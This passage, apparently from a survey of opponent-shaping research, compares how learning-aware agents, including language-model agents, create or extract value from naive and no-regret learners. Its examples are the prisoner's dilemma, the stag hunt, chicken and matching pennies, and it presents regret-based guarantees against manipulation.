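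The evidence from richer games is more encouraging but limited. Meulemans and colleagues also trained COALA-PG agents in CleanUp-lite, the apple-picking game, in a pool where three quarters of the opponents were naive learners. Training those learners from scratch would have taken too long, so they started as copies of the learning-aware agents. The COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained by rival methods. They also zapped each other less than in experiments where they met only naive learners. CleanUp-lite resembles the prisoner's dilemma in that both players gain from restraint and each can punish the other for lacking it. It involves longer sequences of actions, but it doesn't test the mechanism in a game like chicken.

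### Whether the cooperation lasts

Naive learners may be needed to start cooperation but not to sustain it. When Meulemans and colleagues trained extortioners against each other, with no naive learners left in the pool, the extortioners still became cooperative. But some A2C pairs in Weis and colleagues' experiment collapsed under similar conditions.

Hutter's work suggests a reason for such collapses. He started pairs of agents close to a policy that copies the opponent's predicted move. Two naive learners cooperated for a few hundred updates, then began cooperating less. Against a reciprocator that occasionally acts at random, cooperating unconditionally yields slightly more reward than reciprocating, because it avoids rounds of retaliation. Each agent therefore drifted toward unconditional cooperation, which gave the other a reason to defect. Two LOLA agents kept cooperating for all 1,000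 updates, since each took into account that becoming too forgiving would teach the other to defect.

Keeping naive learners in the pool should slow this drift, because they reward conditional behaviour. But these learners earn less when others extort them, which gives whoever deploys them a reason to replace them with shapers or with learners that refuse bad terms. As more people do this, the pool becomes more like the one in which agents starting from scratch never stopped defecting. It is uncertain whether agents that had already learned to cooperate would continue to do so, because the experiments kept the make-up of each pool fixed or changed it on a schedule, and none let the owners of extorted agents withdraw them.

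The training pool used by Weis and colleagues partly avoids this problem. Its fixed strategies are simple programs with no owner who loses money when an agent exploits them, and a developer can generate as many as it likes. The learning agents can also be exploited, but all to a similar degree, so none is always the one being exploited.

That arrangement still works only if every developer trains against varied opponents and the agents don't recognise one another. In practice, agents may recognise another learner by its name or style of play, and in the experiment that information led to defection. But the effect depends on what the information contains. The marker used by Weis and colleagues showed only that the opponent was a learner, not how it would respond. Hutter's agents could predict each other's responses, and they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

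## Features of a game that decide whether value is created or transferred

Hutter's agents used the same learning rule in both games, but they cooperated almost fully in the prisoner's dilemma and missed much of the available payoff in chicken. A game's payoffs determine whether a shaper can increase the players' total payoff or only transfer part of it from one player to the other.

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, isolated the effect of the payoffs. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers computed the best long-run plan for a shaper that knew this rule and shared a game with two Q-learners. When all three players had the same interests, each one's average payoff rose from 0.16 with three Q-learners to 0.24 with the shaper. When the shaper's interests opposed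 the learners', its payoff rose from −0.15 to −0.08 and each learner's fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

Most games mix common interest and conflict. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same small language model in four standard games and one modified game, so the results can be compared directly. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

### Constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do. In matching pennies, that total is 0. Here the shaper wins when the coins match.

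| | Learner shows heads | Learner shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Shaper shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Two naive language models averaged payoffs of −0.03 and 0.03 against each other. When a shaper replaced the first, the shaper averaged 0.99 and the learner −0.99. The learner could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by randomising evenly, so it lost because the shaper could predict its moves.

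For this game, Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because faster learners settled on always showing the same side. Slower learners may be easier to exploit, so the size of the loss may differ in other settings. In a randomly generated zero-sum game with four actions for each player, the shaper of Arslantas and colleagues raised its payoff only from 0.45 to 0.53. Some learning rules limit how much a learner can lose to a shaper, but no shaper can make both players better off in zero-sum games, whatever it is trained to maximise.

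### Stag hunts

In the stag hunt, both players' best outcome is the same.

| | Learner hunts stag | Learner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Shaper hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The difficulty is that hunting stag is risky. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p and hunting hare earns 1 + 2p, so stag is better only when p is above one half. Two naive learners that start below that threshold push each other toward hare. A shaper can hunt stag anyway, losing up to 1 per round, until the learner finds that hunting stag earns more. From then on the shaper has no reason to switch to hare, which would cut its own payoff from 4 to 3. This fits the language-model result, in which a shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96.

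### The prisoner's dilemma

A shaper can create value in the prisoner's dilemma, but it earns the most by defecting while the other agent cooperates. Agents in different experiments with the same basic dilemma have divided the gains very differently.

| Experiment | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Language models, shaper paid extra for mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |
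| SHAPER, plain game | 0, 0 | 1.9, −0.8 |
| SHAPER, gridworld | 5.56, 5.56 | 22.44, 21.49 |

Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment in the first row with learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and their payoffs were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively. The more cooperative learners did slightly worse because the shaper could stop rewarding them sooner. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the result was less extreme. The shaper received 3.50 and the learner 0.53, still below the learner's security level of 1.

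For the second row, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changed nothing else. Mutual cooperation was now the shaper's best outcome, as in the stag hunt. The learner still had the usual incentive to defect, yet its payoff nearly tripled. At the original payoffs, the shaper would have earned about 3.0. In another variant, the shaper received the sum of both players' payoffs, and in the new equilibrium the shaper cooperated and the learner defected.

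The last two rows come from an older study by Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They simplified M-FOS into SHAPER, a single recurrent network whose memory persists while the learner updates. In the plain repeated game (with 2 added to their payoffs), SHAPER exploited naive learners about as much as possible. In the gridworld version, both players earned about four times as much as a pair of naive learners.

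The gridworld was an 8 × 8 board on which agents collected "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one agent hit another with a beam, both received prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and each agent's probability of cooperating was the share of its coins that were cooperate coins. In the first 20 episodes, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. The learner was left with cooperate coins, earned some reward with them, and learned to collect more. One likely reason this version turned out so differently is that the shaper could remove the learner's worse options, which it can't do in the plain game. M-FOS, trained in the same gridworld, earned 15.49 and its learner earned 23.88, so the shaper doesn't always get the larger share.

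Khan and colleagues also tested SHAPER in the coin game, where it scored 4.63 and the learner scored −3.35. Two naive learners playing each other scored 0.47 and 0.26. The researchers warned that a practised agent can take every coin before a beginner reaches it, which stops the beginner from learning. To address this, they gave each agent a view centred on itself, which helped beginners learn. They also paired new learners with an already trained naive agent. Those learners scored −0.3, so the shaper's skill at collecting coins explains little of the learner's loss.

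More recent work confirms that a policy that changes over time can exploit a learner more than any fixed policy. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule called DUOS, which adjusts an agent's policy after each 20-round match using only that agent's own experience. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. At those rates the learner gets about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. When the agent instead played DUOS's final policy from the first match onward, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

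### Chicken and snowdrift

The language models played chicken with these payoffs:

| | Learner swerves | Learner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Shaper goes straight** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

With these payoffs, the total is 4 whenever at least one driver swerves. A shaper that gets the learner to swerve creates value compared with a crash but only transfers it compared with both swerving. In other versions of chicken, the transfer also reduces the total. In Lee and colleagues' version, two swerving drivers get 3 each, but when one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1, so the total falls from 6 to 5.

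In chicken, a learner that expects the shaper to go straight keeps swerving even if it learns well, because swerving is then its best response. The shaper's gain is therefore more secure than in the language models' prisoner's dilemma, where the learner could have improved its payoff by defecting.

Naive learners also reach this outcome by accident. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive language models extra information about past rounds. It averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38, which looked like successful shaping. The researchers then changed the letters the other model used for its actions, which made the informed model more likely to swerve at the start. The informed model then averaged 1.00 and its counterpart 3.00. The initial bias determined who yielded, and the extra information did not help. A shaper facing the relabelled opponent still averaged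 2.99.

The same stubbornness hurts an agent when the other side does not yield. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament for each game, in which every method played all the others. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that the best method in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For chicken and the stag hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt |
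|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

In the game of chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS went straight and DUOS did not yield, so they usually crashed. Naive learners scored far better than SHAPER or M-FOS. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two had learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners.

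In the stag hunt, a player can earn more than its counterpart only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, which pays 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both hunted stag. DUOS out-earned every opponent in this game but finished fifth. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings but had the highest average payoff.

### Which learners can be taught to cooperate

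Whether a shaper can create value in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on how the learner evaluates its actions. Suppose that after each round the learner compares the action it took with the alternative, holding the shaper's move fixed. Defection always scores 1 more than cooperation (it is the *dominant* action). Because this comparison ignores how the learner's cooperation affects the shaper's later moves, the learner comes to defect however generously the shaper rewards cooperation.

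A learner that compares whole strategies over a repeated game gets different feedback, because cooperating with a shaper that plays tit-for-tat earns a higher total payoff than defecting. The language models conditioned each move on the previous round and updated on their total reward from 20 rounds, so their feedback included the shaper's reactions. The simplified learner in earlier examples had only one probability of cooperating, but it could also be taught, because it judged that probability by its payoff over a whole game. A learner that can acquire conditional strategies can also learn to punish the shaper in return.

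Q-learners that choose single-round actions are a partial exception. They update their estimate only for the action they just played, so the other estimate can become outdated. Using the payoffs above, a shaper that can predict the learner's next move could exploit this as follows:

1. When the learner is about to defect, the shaper defects too. The learner's estimate for defection falls toward 0.
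2. When the learner is about to cooperate, the shaper cooperates slightly more than half the time. The estimate for cooperation stays just above 0.
3. The learner keeps cooperating, and because it rarely tries defection, it doesn't discover that defecting now would pay more.

The shaper then earns nearly 1.5 per round and the learner barely more than 0. In the prisoner's dilemma of Arslantas and colleagues, two Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time without any shaping. When a shaper replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% and the shaper's payoff rose from 0.10 to 0.21, because it got the learner to cooperate while it defected. Since the learners already cooperated without shaping, the shaper could create little value but could take a lot from the other player.

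### Side payments and threats

A side payment can make cooperation worthwhile even for a learner that considers only one round at a time. For example, the shaper could pay the learner 1.5 each time the learner cooperates.

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | −0.5, 2.5 | −1, 2 |
| **Shaper defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The learner now earns 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the shaper does. The shaper still prefers to defect, so each gets 0.5, which is better than mutual defection but worse than the 1 each would get from mutual cooperation. A payment of 1.1 would also get the learner to cooperate, but would leave the shaper with 0.9 and the learner with 0.1. If each player paid the other 1.5 for cooperating, both would cooperate and the payments would cancel out.

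Payments make it easier to create value, but the payer still influences how that value is divided. Payments also require a transferable currency and some assurance that the payer will pay. Khan and colleagues point out that methods such as gifting, in which agents give each other rewards, alter the underlying game. Success with gifting is therefore weak evidence about shaping in the original game.

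Threats, by contrast, rarely have to be carried out if the other player believes them. They are more believable when punishing is also the punisher's best move in the current round. The next table gives the punisher's payoff in each case.

| Game | Other player's move | Payoff from punishing | Payoff from giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | 0 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | Hunts hare | 1 | 0 |
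| Chicken | Goes straight | −5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who answers defection with defection loses nothing in that round, although it may lose future cooperation. In chicken, a driver who punishes the other for going straight must go straight too, which gives a payoff 6 lower than swerving, so the other driver has good reason to doubt the threat.

*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) examines what a leader can gain by committing to threats. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 to a lone defector. In a single round, the follower defects whatever strategy the leader commits to. If both defect for 20 rounds, each gets 20 points. If the leader instead commits to cooperate as long as the follower does and to punish any defection afterwards, the follower does best by cooperating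 for 19 rounds and defecting in the last, when it can no longer be punished. The leader then gets 57 points and the follower 62.

In this example the threat benefits both players, although carrying it out would harm them both. The paper adds that leaders in other games have powerful strategies that are not mutually beneficial, so commitment alone doesn't determine who gains. A naive learner can't respond to an announced threat and has to experience the punishment during training, so a shaper suffers more harm from using threats than a leader does when its followers reason ahead.

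### More than two players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended shaping to groups of three to five players. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and each of the others gains 2, which matches the two-player payoffs used here. Cooperating therefore creates more value in a larger group, but each learner has less influence on the shaper's response.

Suppose the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of learners that cooperated in the last round. In a group of n players, one more cooperating learner raises that probability by 1/(n − 1). That increase is worth 2/(n − 1) to that learner.

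| Players | Value created by one act of cooperation | Learner's net gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 7 | −0.50 |

The shaper could instead cooperate only if every learner did. This would restore a learner's full incentive when all the others cooperate, but a single defector would end cooperation for everyone.

Advantage Alignment also has trouble targeting individual agents. In the multi-agent version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, an agent multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same record of its own past gains, so if one agent has harmed it, the formula favours actions that hurt the others as well.

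Souly and colleagues placed one SHAPER agent among naive learners in four kinds of game. It either scored about the same as its co-players or exploited them heavily, particularly in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. In snowdrift, a version of chicken, everybody benefits if somebody clears the road, and those who shovel split the work. SHAPER usually produced higher group welfare than LOLA. But its advantage over a group of naive learners shrank with more players and disappeared in some of the larger games.

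Shaping was hardest in games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited. One was called a stag hunt, but players who stayed home also shared in the catch. With three players, the payoffs were:

| Number of others who hunt | Payoff from hunting | Payoff from staying home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

A player gains by hunting only when exactly one other player hunts. If two others hunt, the player does better by staying home. The game therefore has the stag hunt's coordination problem and chicken's conflict over who does the work.

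Group size matters less than how many cooperators the game requires. One resource-sharing game required at least three cooperators in both its four-player and five-player versions. If each player chose by coin toss, enough would cooperate 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so learners would be more likely to find the good outcome by chance in the larger group.

Adding more shapers had mixed effects. In snowdrift it raised group welfare, because the shapers could settle on a naive learner to do the shovelling. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare peaked when about a third of the players were shapers, because a larger share exploited the remaining learners too much. In the two games that required a majority, two shapers coordinated in groups of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but failed in larger groups. Souly and colleagues selected whole groups of shapers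 that had trained together, so independently developed shapers might coordinate even less well.

### Gains and losses by game

The table gives each player's change in payoff relative to two naive learners trained together. The language-model figures are per round and the gridworld figures are per episode. For the modified dilemma, the shaper's payoff is converted back to the original scale.

| Game | Learner's change | Shaper's change | Joint change |
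|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, language models | −1.02 | +1.02 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, gridworld | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, language models | +2.66 | +2.66 | +5.32 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, language models | −0.90 | +2.96 | +2.06 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma, language models | +1.86 | about +2.0 | about +3.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, gridworld | +15.93 | +16.88 | +32.81 |
| Coin game, gridworld | −3.61 | +4.16 | +0.55 |
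| Chicken, language models | −0.99 | +0.98 | −0.01 |

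## Learners with regret guarantees and what they can lose

In matching pennies, the language-model learner lost almost a point per round to its shaper, though it could have averaged 0 by randomising evenly. Some learning algorithms have a proven limit on their regret, which guarantees that no opponent can keep inflicting a loss like that.

### Two kinds of regret

Let aₜ be the shaper's action in round t, bₜ the learner's action, and u(a, b) the learner's payoff. Over T rounds,

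external regret = max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

swap regret = max over f of Σₜ [u(aₜ, f(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

External regret compares the learner's play with using a single action in every round. Swap regret compares it with play changed by a rule that gives each action its own replacement, such as "play Middle wherever you played Right, and leave everything else alone". A learner is no-regret if, whatever the shaper does, its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round shrinks to 0. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same condition for swap regret, which is stricter.

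Suppose a learner with three actions has played four rounds. The table gives what each action would have paid.

| Round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 0.01 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Right |

The learner earned 0.02. Playing Middle or Right throughout would have earned 0, and playing Left throughout would have lost 1.98, so the learner has no external regret. But it would have earned 2 more by playing Middle in the two rounds when it played Right, so its swap regret is 2, or half a point per round.

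### Mean-based learners

A *mean-based* algorithm keeps a running total of the payoff each action b would have earned so far, S(b) = Σₜ u(aₜ, b), where aₜ is the other player's action in round t. If S(b) is more than γT below the highest total, the algorithm plays b with probability at most γ. Here T is the number of rounds in the game, and γ shrinks toward 0 as T grows.

The standard example is *multiplicative weights*, which plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight and raises the weight when the action would have earned a high payoff. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives an example in which an action's weight doubles each time it would have earned 1. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 in rounds 1 and 2 and the other earns 1 in rounds 3 and 4. The algorithm plays the action that earns 1 with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3, for an expected total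 of 1.7, while either action alone would have earned 2. The probabilities are low in rounds 3 and 4 because the first action still has the weight it built up earlier, and a shaper can exploit that lag.

A learner has to randomise to guarantee low regret. If it always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, an opponent can predict each choice and make it the wrong one. The same is true of every deterministic algorithm, so its regret per round against such an opponent doesn't shrink towards zero.

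### The floor under a no-regret learner

In the long run, a no-regret learner earns at least its security level on average. Let v be that level and m a mixed strategy that guarantees it. Over T rounds, m would have earned an expected total of at least vT against any sequence of the shaper's moves. This total is a weighted average of what the individual actions would have earned, so at least one action would have earned vT or more. A learner with external regret R earns R less than the best single action, so it earns at least vT − R. Its average per round is then at least v − R/T, and R/T shrinks to 0 as T grows.

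How fast the learner's average regret shrinks matters in short games. For multiplicative weights, average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T), where k is the number of actions, h is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and T is the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, k is 2 and h is 3. The learner's average payoff could therefore be as low as −0.50 over 100 rounds, but no lower than −0.05 over 10,000.

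A learner with this guarantee over its single moves could not have gone on averaging −0.14, as the naive learner did against M-FOS.

### What the shaper can always secure

Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy always matches or beats. Under that assumption, the shaper can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, without announcing anything. The shaper plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose other responses in only a vanishing share of rounds.

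In chicken, if the shaper always goes straight, the learner gets 1 for swerving and −5 for going straight, so each crash adds 6 to the learner's regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound for multiplicative weights implies at most about 220 crashes on average. The shaper then averages at least 2.82 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 3.

Deng and colleagues also found three conditions, each of which stops the shaper from getting more than its Stackelberg value in the long run.

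- **The game is constant-sum.** The learner gets at least its security level, so the shaper gets at most the rest of the fixed total. In these games the rest is exactly the Stackelberg value.
- **The learner has no swap regret.** Sort the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the learner's action was a best response to the shaper's average behaviour in that group, or else a swap would have gained something. The shaper could have obtained the same payoff by committing to that average behaviour, so no group pays it more than the Stackelberg value.
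- **The learner has only two actions.** The gain from exchanging the two actions everywhere equals the gain from always playing one plus the gain from always playing the other. If neither of those gains is large, no swap gains much either, so a no-regret learner automatically has no swap regret.

The prisoner's dilemma has two actions and a single-round Stackelberg value of 0, so no shaper can average more than 0 in the long run against a no-regret learner that chooses single moves. The extorted learners in earlier examples chose among conditional strategies for the repeated game, where the shaper's Stackelberg value is close to 1.5. Removing swap regret over those strategies would not protect them from extortion, because a shaper can commit to a fixed extortion policy. It would only remove the additional profit the shaper gets from changing policy at the right moments.

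### A game in which the shaper gets more

A mean-based learner with three actions can lose this protection. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, where the shaper's payoff comes first. In their version the small bonus for Top and Left depends on γ, but here it is 0.01.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
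| **Shaper plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. Suppose the shaper commits to playing Bottom with probability p. The learner then expects 2p − 1 from Middle and 0 from Right, so it plays Middle if p is above one half, and the shaper gets −2. If p is one half or less, the shaper gets 0 from Left and 4p − 2 from Right, which is at most 0. The shaper's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

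The shaper can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second, instead of mixing. The table shows 1,000 rounds of this against the simplest mean-based learner, which plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Ties are broken to keep the figures round. Multiplicative weights behaves in nearly the same way if the game is long enough.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
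|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 5, −500, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0, −495, 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −495, 0, 0 | 990 | 0 |

After the first half, Middle's cumulative payoff is −500, and it takes the whole second half to offset that loss. Until then the learner keeps choosing Right, although Middle would earn it 1 in each of those rounds. The shaper's average payoff is 0.99.

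### Whether the learner paid for it

The learner averages 0 in this game. At the Stackelberg outcome, where the shaper gets 0, the learner would have received 0 if the shaper mixed Top and Bottom equally, or 0.01 if the shaper always played Top. The shaper therefore gained a point per round, while the learner lost at most 0.01. Almost all of the shaper's gain is new value, since the joint payoff rose from about 0 to about 1.

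The learner could not have lost any more, because playing Right guarantees it 0. That is its security level, and a no-regret learner can't be pushed below it. Its swap regret of 495 makes the loss look much larger, because swap regret is calculated as if the shaper would have kept playing Bottom while the learner played Middle, losing 2 per round. A shaper that expected the learner to play Middle would return to its Stackelberg strategy, and the learner would again get about 0.

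Changing one of the shaper's payoffs reverses the conclusion. Suppose the shaper gets 0.5 instead of −2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Middle. The shaper's best commitment is now to play Bottom every time, which gives it 0.5 and the learner 1. Playing Top and then Bottom still earns the shaper 0.99 against the mean-based learner, so it prefers to manipulate, and the learner's payoff falls from 1 to 0. In Braverman's auction, too, the seller's extra revenue comes out of the buyer's gains.

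The learner's own payoffs are identical in the two versions of the game, so a learner with only that information can't determine whether it will lose a point per round or nothing by being manipulable.

### Choosing an algorithm without knowing the opponent

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* starts from this uncertainty. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the shaper's, and it commits to an algorithm before play begins. The algorithm's *menu* is the set of long-run outcomes that a shaper can bring about against it, where an outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. The shaper picks the outcome on the menu that gives it the highest payoff.

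In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat's menu contains only outcomes in which both players cooperate equally often in the long run. A shaper with the usual payoffs therefore does best by always cooperating, and both get 1. A learner with no swap regret ends up defecting almost always, so its menu contains only outcomes in which it defects. The same shaper then picks mutual defection. But a shaper with other payoffs might earn more by cooperating, whatever the learner does.

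| Learner's algorithm | Learner's payoff against a shaper with the usual payoffs | Learner's payoff against a shaper that always prefers to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| No swap regret | 0 | 2 |

One algorithm *dominates* another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible shaper and clearly better against some. Neither algorithm in the table dominates the other. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it. This definition is based only on the learner's payoffs against different shapers, so a Pareto-optimal algorithm can still lead to an outcome that is bad for both players, such as mutual defection.

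The paper proves that all algorithms with no swap regret are Pareto-optimal and have the same menu. This menu consists of the outcomes in which the shaper plays a fixed mix and the learner best-responds, and averages of those outcomes. Every no-regret algorithm's menu includes them, because a shaper can always play a fixed mix and wait for the learner to adapt. The menu for multiplicative weights can be larger. In the three-action game, it also contains the outcome in which the players play Top and Left in half the rounds and Bottom and Right in the other half.

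A larger menu isn't necessarily worse for the learner. If the menu of a no-regret algorithm is a polytope (a shape with flat sides), the algorithm is Pareto-optimal exactly when its menu has the same worst outcomes for the learner as the no-swap-regret menu. Any outcome added to the no-swap-regret menu must therefore give the learner more than its minimum payoff. The added outcome in the three-action game gives the learner only its minimum of 0, and some shapers will choose it over an outcome that would have given the learner 1.

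The paper identifies large classes of games in which some other algorithm dominates every member of the family that includes multiplicative weights. In many cases, the dominating algorithm also has swap regret. Using a manipulable algorithm is not always a mistake, because under some contracts both the employer and the worker gain if the worker uses one.

One suggested approach is to choose a menu first and then build an algorithm for it. Any closed, convex set of outcomes can be a menu as long as, for every mix the shaper might play, it contains an outcome in which the learner gives some response to that mix. A learner that has a guess about what the shaper wants could start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit them both.

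### When the stronger guarantee lowers a player's payoff

A learner can eliminate swap regret with little computation. A construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action and makes each copy responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays that action. With k actions, the bound on average swap regret is at most √k times the earlier bound on external regret, so reaching the same guarantee takes about k times as many rounds. The larger drawback can be strategic, because a player that keeps its own swap regret low gives up some ways of influencing others.

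Brown and colleagues give an example in which a player, A, faces an opponent, B, with no swap regret. A's payoff comes first.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **A plays 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A plays 3** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If A also has no swap regret, B ends up playing 1 and A gets 0. If A only keeps its external regret low, it can do no worse, since none of its payoffs is negative, and it may average as much as 1. The following six rounds, repeated, achieve that:

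- two rounds in which A plays 1 and B plays 3
- two rounds in which both play 2
- one round in which both play 3
- one round in which A plays 3 and B plays 2

A earns 6 over the six rounds, as much as any fixed action would have earned against the same moves by B. B earns 8 and has no swap regret.

A has swap regret because it gets 0 in the two rounds in which both play 2, when playing 3 would have earned it 1. But those rounds make 2 a best response for B. If A switched to 3, B would move to 3 as well. A would then prefer 1, B would respond with 1, and A would get 0 again. By tolerating some swap regret, A becomes a shaper. B averages 4/3, less than the 2 it gets when both play 1.

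The result shows what the right pair of algorithms can achieve, but an arbitrary algorithm with low external regret might still leave A at 0.

Brown and colleagues also give an exact test for whether two learners with no swap regret would both want to keep their algorithms. A pair of such algorithms can be stable only if a single correlated equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player has swap regret) gives both players their Stackelberg values. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection meets this condition because both values are 0. In chicken, each driver's Stackelberg value is 3, but the two payoffs never add up to more than 4, so at least one driver would gain by abandoning its algorithm and committing to go straight.

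### Private information and games with several stages

In a game with simultaneous moves, an algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if it has no swap regret. In auctions and poker, a strategy is a plan for many situations, and it is less clear what swapping one plan for another means. Suppose a bidder bids high half the time when it values the item a lot and half the time when it doesn't. It might toss one coin to settle both cases, or mix two plans that each bid high in only one case. The average behaviour is the same, but replacing one plan with another has different effects.

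In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) resolve the ambiguity by looking at average joint play. They consider every way of splitting it into pieces, each with a fixed strategy for both players, and define *profile swap regret* as the learner's regret under the split that makes it smallest. They prove that an algorithm is non-manipulable in these games if and only if it keeps profile swap regret low. They also construct efficient algorithms that limit the shaper's total gain over its Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. However, calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, which would be an obstacle for an auditor.

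### How hard it is to manipulate well

Against a mean-based learner, the shaper has to plan ahead, because each of its moves shifts the learner's running totals and the learner's next action depends on which total is highest. Deng and colleagues expressed the shaper's best plan as a control problem with these totals as the state, but left open how to solve it.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that no efficient planner can find the best plan against multiplicative weights in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Under the same condition, any efficient planner will in some games lose a constant amount per round compared with the best plan. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every trip between two cities has length 1 or 2. Each of the shaper's actions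 represents a trip, so a planner that could find a nearly optimal sequence of actions could also find a nearly optimal tour.

This hardness result gives learners little practical protection. In the hard games, the number of actions grows with the length of the game. The theorem also concerns nearly optimal plans, while a shaper may be satisfied with a profitable one. For example, the plan that earned 0.99 in the three-action game has only two steps. Assos and colleagues also cite efficient solutions for games in which each player has two actions and for learners with a small, bounded memory.

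A shaper that doesn't know the learner's payoffs must find its Stackelberg strategy by trying moves and watching the responses, and a mean-based learner with a long history responds slowly. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds needed to reach the Stackelberg outcome grows exponentially with the number of the shaper's actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any learner with no swap regret, the kind that is safe from manipulation.

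### Several learners facing one shaper

The owner of an online marketplace may deal with many sellers' pricing algorithms at once. If the sellers shared a private source of random numbers, they could act as a single learner, and the two-player theory would apply. But competitors may not trust one another enough to do that, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that learners' individual guarantees don't necessarily protect them jointly. A shaper picks 0 or 1, and each of two learners earns 1 for matching the shaper's number. The shaper earns 1 when the learners pick different numbers. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same history, so in each round they play 1 with the same probability p, but they draw their numbers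 separately. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p is one half.

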